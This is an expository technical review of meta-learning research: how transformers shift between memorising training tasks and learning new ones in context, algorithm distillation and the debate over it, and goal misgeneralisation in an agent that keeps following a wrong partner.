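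The objection applies fully only when the recordings hardly overlap. Benchmarks often record an agent's entire training, including its early exploration, and many use rewards that differ between tasks almost everywhere. This makes behaviour and task easier to separate than in logs from skilled operators who make no mistakes. A developer who knows the reward functions can relabel such logs. Otherwise, the developer has to get the missing evidence from assumptions about how the tasks differ or from new interaction with them.

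## Transformers that pass from memorising tasks to learning them

Alver and Precup found that RL² had to train on about 10,000 game levels before it did as well on new levels as on the ones it had trained on. The agents' scores gave little information about how their approach changed as the training set grew. Supervised learning makes this easier to study, because an experimenter can generate millions of small tasks and compare a network's predictions with optimal solutions worked out by hand. Kirsch and colleagues did this with transformers. Later studies have explained much of what they saw, though some of their explanations differ.

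### Scrambled pictures and renumbered classes

Kirsch and colleagues started from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes, and generated task $k$ as

$$D^{(k)}=\big\{\big(A^{(k)}\bar x_i,\;\rho^{(k)}(\bar y_i)\big)\big\},\qquad A^{(k)}_{ij}\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\tfrac1{N_x}\right).$$

Here $\bar x_i$ is a picture, written as a list of $N_x$ pixel values, and $\bar y_i$ is its class. The random matrix $A^{(k)}$ mixes all the pixels, and the random permutation $\rho^{(k)}$ renumbers the classes. Both stay the same throughout a task. The mixed picture no longer looks like a digit, but two 3s mixed by the same matrix still tend to resemble each other more than a 3 and a 7 do, so a model can learn the classes from examples.

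The transformer receives 100 scrambled pictures one at a time. It predicts the class of each picture, then receives the correct label with the next one. With few training tasks, it can succeed without using the labels, because it can identify the matrix from the mixed pixels, and in training each matrix always comes with the same numbering of the classes. The matrix is then a spurious cue, like the wall colour in the box example.

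Kirsch and colleagues measured how much accuracy improved from the first picture to the last on training tasks, on new tasks made from the same dataset, and on new tasks made from Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothing. As the number of training tasks grew, the results passed through three phases.

| Phase | Gain on training tasks | Gain on new tasks | Gain on new tasks from another dataset |
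|---|---|---|---|
| Task memorisation | None | None | None |
| Task identification | Yes | None | None |
| General learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the top row, the transformer does not improve on training tasks because it answers correctly from the first picture, and it does not improve on new tasks because its answers stay wrong.

General learning required at least $2^{13}=8{,}192$ tasks. A transformer trained only on scrambled MNIST labelled 62% of the clothing pictures correctly after 99 examples, while a classifier trained from scratch on the same examples by gradient descent got 51% right. The transformer scored only 19% on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, where guessing gives 10%.

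Kirsch and colleagues trained a small transformer with 32 random seeds for each number of tasks. Near the boundary between memorising and generalising, at around 6,000 tasks, the outcome depended on chance. Some runs found a general solution and others memorised, with almost none in between. With more tasks, every run generalised. The general solutions also had lower training loss, so better optimisation would have favoured them. On Yin and colleagues' pose problem, by contrast, the memorising solution had the lower training error.

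### Model size, memory and a long plateau

The model also had to be large enough. Beyond a certain size, the transformer could fit a seemingly unlimited number of tasks. An ordinary classifier that saw one picture at a time could fit only a number of tasks proportional to its size, and it never generalised to new ones.

The size of a model's memory mattered more than its number of weights. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier example. In Kirsch and colleagues' standard model, the vectors used to look up those examples hold 256 numbers per example in each of four layers, or about 100,000 numbers for 100 examples. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, had to compress the same information into a hidden state of size 256. After 99 examples, it labelled 25% of MNIST pictures correctly, against 74% for the transformer. When Kirsch and colleagues varied the memory of several architectures,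 those with similar amounts performed similarly, even though their numbers of weights differed widely. Larger LSTMs were harder to train, though, so memory may not explain the whole gap between the LSTM and the transformer. Memory size could matter for RL² as well, since it also adapts through a recurrent network's hidden state.

Training on more tasks also lengthened the initial plateau in the loss. With 65,536 tasks, the loss hardly moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. During this plateau, the transformer picked up small biases in the training data and got worse on new tasks. Larger batches shortened the plateau. A developer who stops training before the plateau ends could wrongly conclude that extra tasks don't help.

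Using one fixed numbering of the classes for part of each batch removed the plateau, and general learning still followed. This is surprising because fixed numbering allowed networks to memorise in Yin and colleagues' experiments. The results probably differ because the rest of each batch still had random numberings, so memorising the fixed one could lower the loss but not minimise it.

### Running out of room, or losing a race

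Limited capacity is the obvious explanation for the threshold, but it can't explain why some seeds memorised and others generalised, because those runs had networks of the same size and the same number of tasks. The idea is that a network can store only so many tasks, and beyond that number only a method that works on any task keeps the loss low. The memorising runs fit this account, since their loss rose with the number of tasks.

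In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) tested the capacity explanation on a simpler problem. Each of $K$ random items has a fixed label, +1 or −1. The network sees $N=100$ labelled items and then one of them again without its label. It can recall the label from its weights, or find the item in the context and copy its label. Only copying works for new items. The network switched from recall to copying at about $K=10{,}000$.

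Their theory treats recall and copying as separate circuits whose outputs add up. Let $c(t)$ be the average probability that the recall circuit still gives to the wrong label at training time $t$. The copying circuit grows at a rate proportional to $c(t)/N$, because it can improve only by correcting errors that remain. If recall becomes perfect early enough, there is nothing left to correct and copying never develops. It does develop if

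$$N\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{-\beta_0}\;<\;2\int_0^\infty c(t)\,dt\;\propto\;K^{0.7}.$$

The left-hand side is the time copying would take to form with no competition. It depends on $\beta_0$, the initial strength of the copying circuit's preference for matching items, but not on the number of items $K$. The right-hand side measures how long recall takes to become accurate, and it grows with $K$. Nguyen and Reddy measured it by training the recall circuit alone. It was finite for every $K$ they tried between 500 and 50,000, so the recall circuit could have memorised far more items than there were at the threshold, and copying took over because it formed sooner.

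The theory also explains why seeds give different results. The random starting value $\beta_0$ appears in an exponent, so small differences in the initial weights can decide whether copying or memorisation wins out. In about 250 runs near the threshold, copying usually appeared early or not at all. The theory places the threshold where the two are evenly matched, and predicts that it grows with context length $N$ as $N^{1.43}$. The experiments gave an exponent of 1.41. Doubling the context length therefore raises the threshold by a factor of about 2.7, so no single number of tasks is enough for every problem.

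### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the same transition without reference to circuits. They describe a transformer's predictions as a weighted average of two ideal predictors. One assumes that the current task is among the $K$ training tasks, which is task identification. The other assumes only that the task comes from the distribution that produced them, which is general learning. After $t$ training steps, the log odds in favour of identification are

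$$\eta(t,K)=\gamma\,t^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(K)-\Delta C(K).$$

$\Delta L(K)$ is how much lower the training loss is with identification, and $\Delta C(K)$ is a penalty for the extra complexity of identification, which requires storing all $K$ tasks. Early in training the penalty dominates and the transformer generalises. As training continues, the term containing $\Delta L(K)$ grows until it outweighs the penalty, and the transformer shifts to identification. With three constants fitted to 11 training runs, the formula's probabilities correlated at 0.98 or higher with the transformers' behaviour on three kinds of problem.

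The close fit doesn't establish the cause. The preference for simple solutions is an assumption, and Wurgaft and colleagues estimate complexity by running file compressors on each predictor's code and data. The formula gives one value for each combination of $t$ and $K$, so, unlike the race, it can't explain why runs that differ only in their seeds have different outcomes.

Wurgaft and colleagues found that transformers with wider layers were more likely to memorise, which seems to conflict with Kirsch and colleagues' finding that general learning needs a large model. Both findings can be true if a model needs a minimum size to learn from examples at all, and extra width beyond that mostly makes memorising easier.

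Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive the order of events without fitting any constants. Their documents consist of words drawn at random from one of $K$ topics, and each topic is a list of word frequencies. A general predictor counts the words so far. If word $a$ has appeared $n_a$ times among $t$ words, and the vocabulary has $V$ words, it gives that word a probability of

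$$\frac{n_a+1}{t+V}.$$

Learning this rule means estimating about $V^2$ numbers, however many topics there are. Identification requires the frequencies of every topic, which is $K(V-1)$ numbers. With 32 words and 512 topics, the general rule requires 1,024 numbers and identification requires 15,872. With ten times as many topics, identification would need ten times as much data, while the general rule would need no more. Results for one-layer transformers closely matched both predictions. At least for this problem, the number of values to be estimated gives the complexity penalty a concrete basis.

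### The circuits behind each solution

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied the internal circuits of a two-layer transformer trained on sequences from $K$ Markov chains. Each chain is a table of probabilities for moving from one of ten states to the next. To find the circuits, they replaced the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed.

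The transformer used an induction head for general learning. This circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current state in the sequence and reads off what followed them, which works for any chain. The other solution used what Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head, which averages information about neighbouring states into a single vector. A later layer uses that vector to retrieve the probabilities of a known chain. This is task identification, because the network uses the context to pick out a chain, although Gibson and colleagues describe it as memorisation.

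They confirmed this by taking the vector from a sequence produced by one chain and inserting it while the transformer processed a sequence from another chain. The transformer then predicted according to the first chain. The memory swap in the box example works the same way.

The number of chains determined which circuit the transformer ended up with.

| Number of training chains | Course of training |
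|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Task identification develops and general learning does not |
| About 94 to 7,000 | General learning develops, then gives way to task identification |
| Above about 7,000 | General learning develops and remains |

Two interventions show that learning speed determines the threshold of 94. Slowing the learning of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold, although the architecture, and therefore the capacity, stayed the same. Giving the network the identity of each chain, which speeds up memorisation, raised the threshold about tenfold.

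Capacity seems to matter at 7,000 tasks. In a simplified version of the recognition circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that retrieves the probabilities cut the corresponding threshold by a factor of ten. The race and the capacity limit therefore both exist, but at very different numbers of tasks, which may be why experiments that found only one threshold supported different explanations.

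The upper threshold is less certain than the lower one. Gibson and colleagues estimated it from how long general learning lasted before it was replaced, a delay that grew roughly as $(7000-K)^{-2}$. By that rule, the delay with 6,000 chains is 25 times the delay with 2,000. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains the transformer had memorised, put the threshold nearer 5,000. Neither method can easily distinguish a network that will never switch from one that will switch after a very long time.

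In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the delay before a transformer switches to identification is finite as long as identification has a noticeably lower loss, and approaches infinity as the two predictors become equally good. Even with many tasks, they saw transformers drift slowly towards identification. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), however, reports a threshold number of tasks above which transformers never left the general solution. It suggests limited capacity, too little training or a loss of the network's ability to change as possible causes, but does not settle the question.

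### Why general learning can disappear

The network shifts from general learning to task identification mainly because identification performs better on the training tasks. Picking out one of $K$ known chains takes fewer observations than estimating an unknown chain from scratch. Once the network can identify chains, further training makes it rely more on identification, and its loss on new chains rises. The colour reader had the same kind of advantage over the two searchers.

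Nguyen and Reddy's problem is different because recall and copying can each bring the training loss close to zero. In their simplified model, copying disappeared only when a penalty on large weights applied to the copying circuit. Recall kept improving slowly after copying had appeared. As recall handled more of the training items, copying contributed less, and the penalty eliminated it by shrinking the circuit's weights.

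A weight penalty can therefore destroy general learning if it is applied to the wrong part of the network. Yin and colleagues' regulariser avoids this by not penalising the weights that process the examples.

Separate circuits aren't necessary for general learning to come and go. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, found the same sequence in kernel regression, a method that combines fixed features and has no circuits to form. Each of their tasks is a linear function with weights $\beta$, and the model has to predict its value at a new point from a few noisy examples. The best prediction for the $K$ training tasks is an average of their answers,

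$$\frac{\sum_k w_k\,\beta_k^{\top}x}{\sum_k w_k},\qquad w_k=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\sum_i\big(y_i-\beta_k^{\top}x_i\big)^2\Big),$$

where $x$ is the new point, $(x_i,y_i)$ are the examples and $\epsilon$ is the size of the noise. A training task that fits the examples badly gets almost no weight.

As training data grows, kernel regression learns the terms of this function, starting with the simplest. At first it predicts from the average training task. After learning the terms up to degree three, it comes close to ridge regression, a standard method that works for any linear function. Learning the more complex terms then moves its predictions towards the nearest training task. General learning is thus a stage on the way to task identification, and the model handles new tasks at this stage because it still underfits the training objective.

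Turnbull and Simon also tested this idea on transformers. They kept the number of training tasks the same but removed the finer statistical irregularities that distinguish a finite set of tasks from a smooth Gaussian distribution. The transformers then took much longer to memorise. A large number of tasks may therefore help mainly because a large random sample has fewer such irregularities.

Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solved the training of a simplified one-layer model exactly. With ten training tasks, the model's error on new tasks rose during training while its training error fell close to zero. With 100 tasks, both errors fell. But each task appeared in only one training example, so adding tasks also added data, and the two effects can't be separated.

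### The spread of tasks matters as well as their number

In most of these experiments, the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on only some of the possible tasks. Each task was again a linear function, but here its ten weights formed a unit vector, so every task was a point on a sphere. The training tasks lay within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed direction, and the test tasks could lie anywhere on the sphere.

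When $\phi$ was below about 120°, the transformers did well only on new tasks from inside the training region. Above 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, including on tasks almost opposite the centre of the training region. The optimal predictor for the training distribution can't do this, because it gives zero probability to every task outside the region. The transformers did better than this predictor on distant tasks because they had not fully learned the optimal solution.

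To separate spread from number, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models: four for each combination of 12 angles, from 15° to 180°, and 10 numbers of tasks, from 4 to 2,048. The models fell into three groups:

- Those with too few tasks failed on new tasks even inside the training region.
- Those with many tasks from a narrow region handled new tasks inside it but not outside.
- Those with many tasks from a wide region handled new tasks everywhere.

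Adding more tasks from a narrow region therefore did not make up for the lack of spread.

The 120° threshold hardly changed with the number of layers or the number of weights in the linear function, but noise in the labels raised it to about 135°. A region of 120° is already large, covering about 94% of a sphere in ten dimensions and 75% in three. The result shows that a transformer can fill in a missing part of a broad, symmetrical range, which is much easier than extending a small range outwards.

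### What an agent's own data could change

All this evidence comes from supervised learning or sequence prediction, where the networks' predictions did not affect the context they received. An agent has to collect its own context, which could change whether it memorises tasks or learns a general method. General learning has an early advantage in these experiments partly because the context is informative from the first training step. An agent that explores badly would lose that advantage. Memorisation could make exploration worse, because an agent that already knows what to do in its training tasks has no reason to explore them. Both effects would probably raise the number of tasks needed for general learning, but none of these studies measured them.

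Exploration can also reduce an agent's return. A classifier that relies on its context makes errors on the first few examples, while an agent may have to spend much of an episode searching, or risk ending it early, as in ModifiedCoinrun. This widens the gap in training return between an agent that recognises its task at once and one that has to search. By Wurgaft and colleagues' reasoning, memorisation should replace general learning sooner when the gap is wider. The agent's data also change as its policy improves, whereas the theories assume a fixed source of examples.

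A finite set of tasks rewards identification regardless of who collects the data, as Tamar and colleagues showed with slot machines. Limits on how many tasks a network can store should also apply to agents. The thresholds don't transfer, since they ranged from 94 to about 10,000 even among these simple problems. The match between Nguyen and Reddy's figure and Alver and Precup's 10,000 levels is probably a coincidence. Seth and colleagues note that benchmarks for continual reinforcement learning typically contain at most hundreds of tasks, which is too few to look for a threshold in the thousands.

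RL²'s decline on unseen goals in Lee and Chung's grid may be a reinforcement learning example of an agent losing a general ability to learn, or its early successes may have come from wandering into the goal by chance. Recording the return in each episode throughout training would help distinguish these explanations, because only an agent that has learned to search should go straight to the goal once it has found it.

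## Transformer agents meant to learn new control tasks from context

The transformers in those experiments received their examples from the experimenter. Other researchers have tried to build agents that gather their own, and that learn an unfamiliar control task by trial and error while their weights stay fixed. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, do this by imitation:

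1. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learns each of many tasks from scratch. The developer saves the whole learning history, from the first clumsy episodes to the last good ones.
2. A transformer receives a stretch of one history that spans several episodes and learns to predict each action.
3. At meta-test, the transformer acts in a new task, and its own recent experience becomes its context.

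Training minimises

$$-\sum_n\sum_t\log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)}\mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},o_t^{(n)}\big),$$

where $a_t^{(n)}$ is the source algorithm's action at time $t$ in history $n$, $o_t^{(n)}$ is its observation and $h_{t-1}^{(n)}$ is its earlier experience. Since the source algorithm improves over a history, its next action tends to be slightly better than the ones in the context. A transformer that predicts this action well should therefore improve on what it has just done, and its better episodes then become the context for further improvement.

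Laskin and colleagues tested this in rooms with hidden goals. In Dark Room, the agent knows its position on a nine-by-nine grid and earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends on the goal. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent must find an invisible key before an invisible door. Watermaze is a three-dimensional maze that the agent sees as images. The transformer improved from episode to episode in all three tasks. It matched RL² in the grid rooms and came within 13% of it in Watermaze.

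The transformer also learned a new task in fewer steps than the algorithms it imitated. Laskin and colleagues attribute this to the histories it was trained on. In the grid rooms, the source algorithm ran 100 copies of an agent at once, and the transformer imitated each copy's history separately. Each history contained only a fraction of the total experience. When the source ran a single copy, keeping only every tenth episode had a similar effect.

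The early failures in the histories seem essential. A transformer trained only on expert episodes failed to explore in most settings. Like the corridor recordings, in which nobody walked to the wrong end, expert episodes contain no examples of what to do when no reward arrives.

The most relevant test for meta-overfitting used slot machines with ten arms. The rewards were under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time during training and under even-numbered arms 95% of the time at meta-test. The source algorithm was UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard rule that favours arms that have given high rewards or that it has rarely tried. RL² learned only the training version, while the distilled agent did nearly as well as UCB on the reversed one. This may be because RL² earns more reward in training by trying odd arms first, whereas the transformer is trained to imitate UCB, which starts with no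 preference among the arms.

### Learning, or remembering where the reward was

Some readers took these results as evidence of a mesa-optimiser, a trained network that itself runs an optimisation process. *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this. Dark Room has only 81 tasks, one for each possible goal cell, and they are nearly identical. An agent can solve them by wandering until it earns a reward and then returning to that place, which requires no general learning algorithm. Such an agent uses its context only to identify which of the 81 cells is the goal.

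Dark Key-to-Door may not fully answer the first objection, because an agent can solve an unseen combination of key and door positions by remembering the two positions separately. The environment has $81^2=6{,}561$ tasks, and training covered fewer than 2,000 of them. But if the 2,000 training histories sampled positions at random, each cell held the key about 25 times and the door about 25 times, so the parts of each task were familiar from training.

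A harder version of Dark Room has 289 cells and gives a reward only once per episode. With episodes of 20 steps, searching every cell takes at least 15 episodes. When Laskin and colleagues tested different context lengths, near-optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes. An agent with a context that short can't keep track of every cell it has ruled out, so its success doesn't imply that it searches systematically.

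In reply to the post, one reader thought that the simple rule might explain the results but that some real distillation could also be happening. Another asked about Watermaze, where the goal can be anywhere in a continuous space. The post's author answered that the goal still stays in the same place between episodes, so returning to the last successful position works there too. A further objection was that an agent can learn only from what fits in its context, which would be far too little in a large environment with random outcomes.

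Whether imitation encourages task identification depends on how much of the history the transformer sees. The source algorithm knows about task $m$ only through its own experience, so given its complete history $h_t$,

$$P(a_t\mid h_t,m)=P(a_t\mid h_t).$$

A transformer given the complete history could predict the source's actions perfectly without any information about the set of training tasks. Given only the last few episodes, it has to infer what the source learned earlier, and recognising the task helps with that. Recording the 100 copies separately leaves out more of the relevant information, because each copy also benefited from the others' experience. UCB's choices, by contrast, depend only on the pulls so far, which may help to explain why the distilled agent coped with the reversed slot machines.

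*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, a later LessWrong post by Steven Byrnes, makes a broader objection. A reinforcement learning algorithm may change its weights over millions of steps, and a transformer with fixed weights would have to reproduce the effect of those changes in its activations. Byrnes argues that this fails when new concepts build on one another, because the transformer has a limited number of layers to work them out each time it processes its context. One commenter replied that a language model can output intermediate conclusions and use them as input, which gives it more computation steps. Dark Room can't settle this disagreement because its agent has to remember only one location.

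### One task under many random projections

The first LessWrong post described a result that would count as strong evidence for a general learning algorithm: an agent trained on Dark Room that learned a different kind of task, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes, from context alone. In a later discussion on the forum, a reader offered a possible example. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, also train a transformer on learning histories, in this case from PPO. They create variety by scrambling the data, much as their earlier work did with handwritten digits. For each new task $j$, they draw two random matrices and apply them throughout the history:

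$$D_j=\{(S_j s_i,\;A_j a_i,\;r_i,\;d_i)\}.$$

The matrix $S_j$ mixes the numbers in every observation $s_i$, and the matrix $A_j$ mixes those in every action $a_i$. The rewards $r_i$, the end-of-episode markers $d_i$ and the physics stay the same, but the agent can no longer rely on each number describing the same joint or each action having the same effect. The tasks become mutually exclusive, because the same observation requires different actions under different matrices.

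The test problems in *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* include a robot arm, a cart that balances a pole, and the half-cheetah, none of which were in the meta-training distribution. An agent can't solve these problems just by recognising a training task, because scrambling one robot's observations doesn't generally turn it into another robot. The tests are therefore much closer to what the sceptics asked for than a new goal in the same room. However, the group described the transfer results as "early" in its talk on the work, so they are only preliminary evidence of a general learner.

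The comparison with PPO on a single task is weaker still. The context contains episodes from every $g$-th policy PPO produced, where $g$ is the gap. With a gap of 8, one step of improvement for the transformer corresponds to eight for PPO. Participants in the LessWrong discussion noted that the transformer was nearly optimal after about 40 episodes, while PPO was still struggling. They inferred that the transformer's training data came from a PPO run about eight times as long. On a task it has trained on, the transformer may therefore be retrieving a good policy from its weights once the context shows some progress. The reader who offered the work as a counterexample conceded much of this for the single-task result but was less sure that it explained the transfer to other robots.

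The usual method draws a new random matrix for each environment. A later paper, *Free Random Projection for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Hayase, Collins and Inoue, 2026), instead draws a few base matrices and multiplies them in different orders. It treats each product as a word and each base matrix as a letter. With two base matrices and words of eight letters, there are $2^8=256$ possible projections, and words that start with the same letters share the first part of their products. Multiplying independent random rotations only produces another random rotation, so the important change is in how the projections relate to one another.

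Hayase and colleagues show what this does to the similarities between projected inputs. If $K$ is the matrix of those similarities, its effective dimension is

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\mathrm{Tr}\big[K(K+\gamma I)^{-1}\big],$$

which roughly counts the directions in which the inputs vary by more than a threshold $\gamma$. For a fixed number of words, longer words lower this count. Hayase and colleagues offer this as a possible reason for better generalisation and don't claim that it guarantees higher returns.

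They trained recurrent agents, not transformers, on several small games that require memory, and tested them on a type of game left out of training. The table shows the scores of their agents that used a GRU, a common recurrent network. The first number is the best average score on the left-out game at any point in training, and the second is the score at the end.

| Game left out of training | Standard projection | Free projection |
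|---|---|---|
| Stateless Cartpole | 2.90, then 2.10 | 4.08, then 3.63 |
| Higher Lower | 0.18, then −1.84 | 2.13, then 0.65 |
| Minesweeper | −1.31, then −1.64 | −0.69, then −0.89 |
| Repeat First | −4.88, then −8.24 | −4.48, then −8.21 |
| Repeat Previous | −7.66, then −11.61 | −6.04, then −6.81 |

The drop from the first number to the second is a sign of meta-overfitting, and on Repeat Previous the new method removes most of it. On Repeat First the method makes no difference by the end. Hayase and colleagues chose the best word length for each game by its score on that same game, so part of the gain may come from that selection. The best length ranged from two to eight, and the longest words were often not the best, so a lower effective dimension can't be the whole explanation.

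### Recognising an environment and learning one

An agent's returns alone rarely show whether it is learning a new environment or matching it to an old one, and predictions are easier to analyse. *Context and Diversity Matter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies world models that predict the next observation from an action and a long context, and distinguishes two ways of doing this. In environment recognition, the weights hold a model of every training environment and the context determines how much to trust each one, which is task identification. In environment learning, the network infers from the context what usually follows each state and action.

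They derive an upper limit on each method's prediction error in a new environment. For recognition, the limit has two parts. The first is the error in identifying an environment, which grows with the number of training environments and shrinks with the square root of the context length, but never exceeds the largest difference between two training environments. The second is the best matching error, the mismatch between the new environment and the closest stored model, which more context does not reduce. The limit for environment learning does not include a matching error. It grows with the number of possible states, actions and observations, and shrinks with the square root of the context length.

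These limits are loose. With ten fully visible states, four actions and 95% confidence, the limit for environment learning applies only after about 52,000 steps, when it allows an error of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues compare the two limits to predict which method training will produce, but the actual errors could be far below both, so the experiments matter more here than the theory.

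The first set used a cart that balances a pole, with varying gravity, masses and pole lengths. A model trained on four versions predicted those four well and new ones badly. Training on 8,000 versions from a narrow range worked about as well as training on 16 from a wide range, and training on 8,000 from the wide range was clearly best. With that much variety, though, the model did worse than the four-version model until it had about ten steps of context. A copy of the four-version model from early in training also handled new versions much better than the fully trained one, so general learning again gave way to identification as training went on.

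Wang and colleagues then used the true dynamics of the training carts to calculate the best matching error for each of 130 new carts. A model that only recognises environments should rarely do better than this. The upper range of errors was close to the best matching error for the model trained on four versions, and fell below it for models trained on more. These models had therefore learned something about the new carts that no stored cart could have provided.

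A larger experiment with simulated mazes varied the number of mazes and the length of the recordings separately. Every dataset contained 320 million images, in recordings of either 10,000 or 100 images. The table shows how accurately the next image was predicted after a context of 10,000 images, measured as peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (higher is better). The last column shows how much accuracy in new mazes improved as the context grew from one image to 10,000.

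| Training data | Training mazes | New mazes | Improvement in new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 mazes, long recordings | 25.05 | 24.65 | 8.28 |
| 32,000 mazes, short recordings | 20.48 | 20.31 | 1.86 |
| 128 mazes, long recordings | 26.00 | 21.52 | 3.98 |
| 128 mazes, short recordings | 21.77 | 19.63 | 1.62 |

Combining varied mazes with long recordings improved results far more than either did alone. The model trained on long recordings of 128 mazes was the most accurate on its training mazes but scored 4.48 decibels lower on new ones, as a model that recognises environments would. The models trained on short recordings were never trained on contexts longer than 100 images, which could explain some of their poor results at 10,000. But the 32,000-maze version was already behind at 100 images, scoring 19.63 against 23.17 for its counterpart trained on long recordings.

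Shuffling some of the images in the context also hurt the model trained on 32,000 mazes more than the one trained on 128. This supports the same reading, because a model that learns from its context should be hurt more by errors in it. But none of these models had to choose actions. Their context came from a route planner with added noise, so the experiments don't show whether an agent would explore well enough to gather such context itself.

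### New families of tasks in Meta-World

Meta-World tests agents that choose their own actions, and its ML10 and ML45 tests each hold out five families of tasks from training. A family is one kind of job for the robot arm, such as opening a drawer, with varying positions. In early tests by Yu and colleagues, RL² and MAML succeeded only about a third of the time on ML10's held-out families.

METTA, the agent by Najar and colleagues, succeeds more than half the time on new task families. In their tests, it beat the other methods, including RL², VariBAD and several transformers, by up to about 40 percentage points. All the methods had the same limited practice, so part of the margin may reflect how quickly METTA trains. RL²'s earlier result suggests that METTA's lead would be smaller over agents with more practice.

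METTA replaces a transformer's record of every past step with a memory that is itself a small network, $f_{\mathcal M}$. At each step, the agent turns its latest experience into two vectors, $k_t$ and $v_t$, and adjusts the memory's weights $\mathcal M$ so that it predicts one from the other:

$$\mathcal M_t=\mathcal M_{t-1}-\eta_t\,\nabla_{\mathcal M}\,\tfrac12\big\|f_{\mathcal M}(k_t)-v_t\big\|^2.$$

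Here $\eta_t$ is a learned step size. These weights keep changing at meta-test, unlike those of Laskin and colleagues' transformer, but they reset at the start of every episode. The agent saves a summary vector at the end of each episode and uses the earlier summaries to choose actions.

Without the summaries of earlier episodes, the agent's success on ML10's new families stayed at around 30%, so the full agent does benefit from its context. Switching off the changes to the memory's weights had little effect on success, probably because the goal is visible in ML10 and the agent mainly has to identify the family. When Najar and colleagues hid the goal in a pushing task, switching off these changes greatly reduced success in the first episode, and the agent had not fully caught up with the full version after 25 episodes.

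METTA also searched more effectively in a maze that gave no reward until the agent reached the goal. It covered 45% of the maze and took 195 steps on average, while two transformer agents covered 33% and 25% and took 373 and 427 steps. But the test tasks differed from the 100 training tasks only in the start and goal positions. The LessWrong objection to Dark Room therefore applies here too, although the agent has a harder search before it finds anything to remember.

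Najar and colleagues also plotted METTA's context vectors for ML10. Vectors from the same family lie close together, and those from new families lie near related training families. They interpret this as a sign of generalisation beyond memorisation. The pattern does suggest that the agent has more than a separate label for each training task, but task identification alone could produce it. An agent that matched every new family to the most similar training family and reused the old behaviour would show the same pattern. An experimenter could test for this by giving METTA the context vector of the closest training family while it works on a new one. If it succeeded as often as with its own vector, matching would be enough to explain its score.

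## An agent that follows its partner even when this loses reward

The transformer agents had to discover each new task through their own actions. An agent can also learn from a partner that already knows the task, so that it doesn't have to explore. The Cultural General Intelligence Team (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, trained an agent at DeepMind to do this in unfamiliar simulated worlds. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, then paired the agent with a partner that was always wrong, and the agent kept following it despite losing reward.

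### Coloured spheres in a hidden order

The world contains hills, obstacles and coloured spheres, and the agent has to visit the spheres in a cyclic order that changes from episode to episode. The agent earns 1 point for the first sphere it enters. After that, it gains 1 for each correct sphere and loses 1 for each wrong one, and after a mistake it continues as if it had started from that sphere. Following the order in reverse earns the same reward. Five spheres therefore allow 12 cycles, so a random guess is right one time in 12.

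The agent receives the reward from its previous step and input from a range sensor, which detects objects and the colours of the spheres. An LSTM with a hidden state of 512 numbers carries information through each 1,800-step episode and resets at the end. The design is close to RL², and in principle the agent can work out the order from its own rewards.

In training, the partner is a scripted bot that knows the order in which to visit the spheres. The bot disappears and reappears at random during an episode, which gives the agent a reason to remember the route. The agent earns reward only for its own visits, not for following the bot, but an extra training loss trains its memory to track the bot's position. Agents without this loss, without a memory or without a partner scored zero, and those that trained alone learned to avoid the spheres.

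In 1,000 trials, every correct full cycle the finished agent completed went in the direction the bot had shown, although the reverse direction gave the same reward. The agent also followed recordings of a human player. It could follow bots whose movements were 50% random, though it had not encountered such bots in training.

### The test with a wrong partner

Shah and colleagues tested the agent in worlds with obstacles and five spheres, with 100 random seeds for each kind of partner. The partner now stayed for the whole episode. One kind, the "anti-expert", always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it and got a "significantly negative" return, far below the 0 or 1 usually earned by doing nothing or acting at random.

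An agent that followed an anti-expert through 24 spheres would earn 1 point for the first and lose 1 for each of the other 23, for a return of −22. For comparison, a bot that knows the correct order averages about 23.5 points in a flat five-sphere world without obstacles.

The Cultural General Intelligence Team had already recorded related behaviour in single episodes, some of which changed the partner halfway through.

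| Partner in the first half | Partner in the second half | What the agent does in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | Fails to find the order |
| Right | Absent | Repeats the right order |
| Right | Wrong | Follows the wrong order |
| Wrong | Absent | Repeats the wrong order |

The last row shows that the agent stores the demonstration as the solution to the task and keeps following it when alone, even though its own rewards contradict it. The fault therefore goes beyond moving towards whatever the partner is near.

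### Why the agent learns to rely on the partner

In training, the agent can learn the order from either its partner's route or its own rewards, but it loses less reward by using the route. With five spheres, an agent that tests the possibilities sensibly can find the order after fewer than two mistakes on average. Each mistake turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 1, so experimenting loses the agent less than 4 points out of about 24. Following a reliable partner avoids even this small loss. It is also much easier to learn, since the agents that trained alone never discovered how to experiment.

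The partner's route is therefore a spurious cue, like the wall colour in the box example. Unlike with the wall colour, the agent has to observe the route during the episode and remember it, so it does use its context. The agent copes with new worlds and new orders, and fails only when the link between the route and the reward changes.

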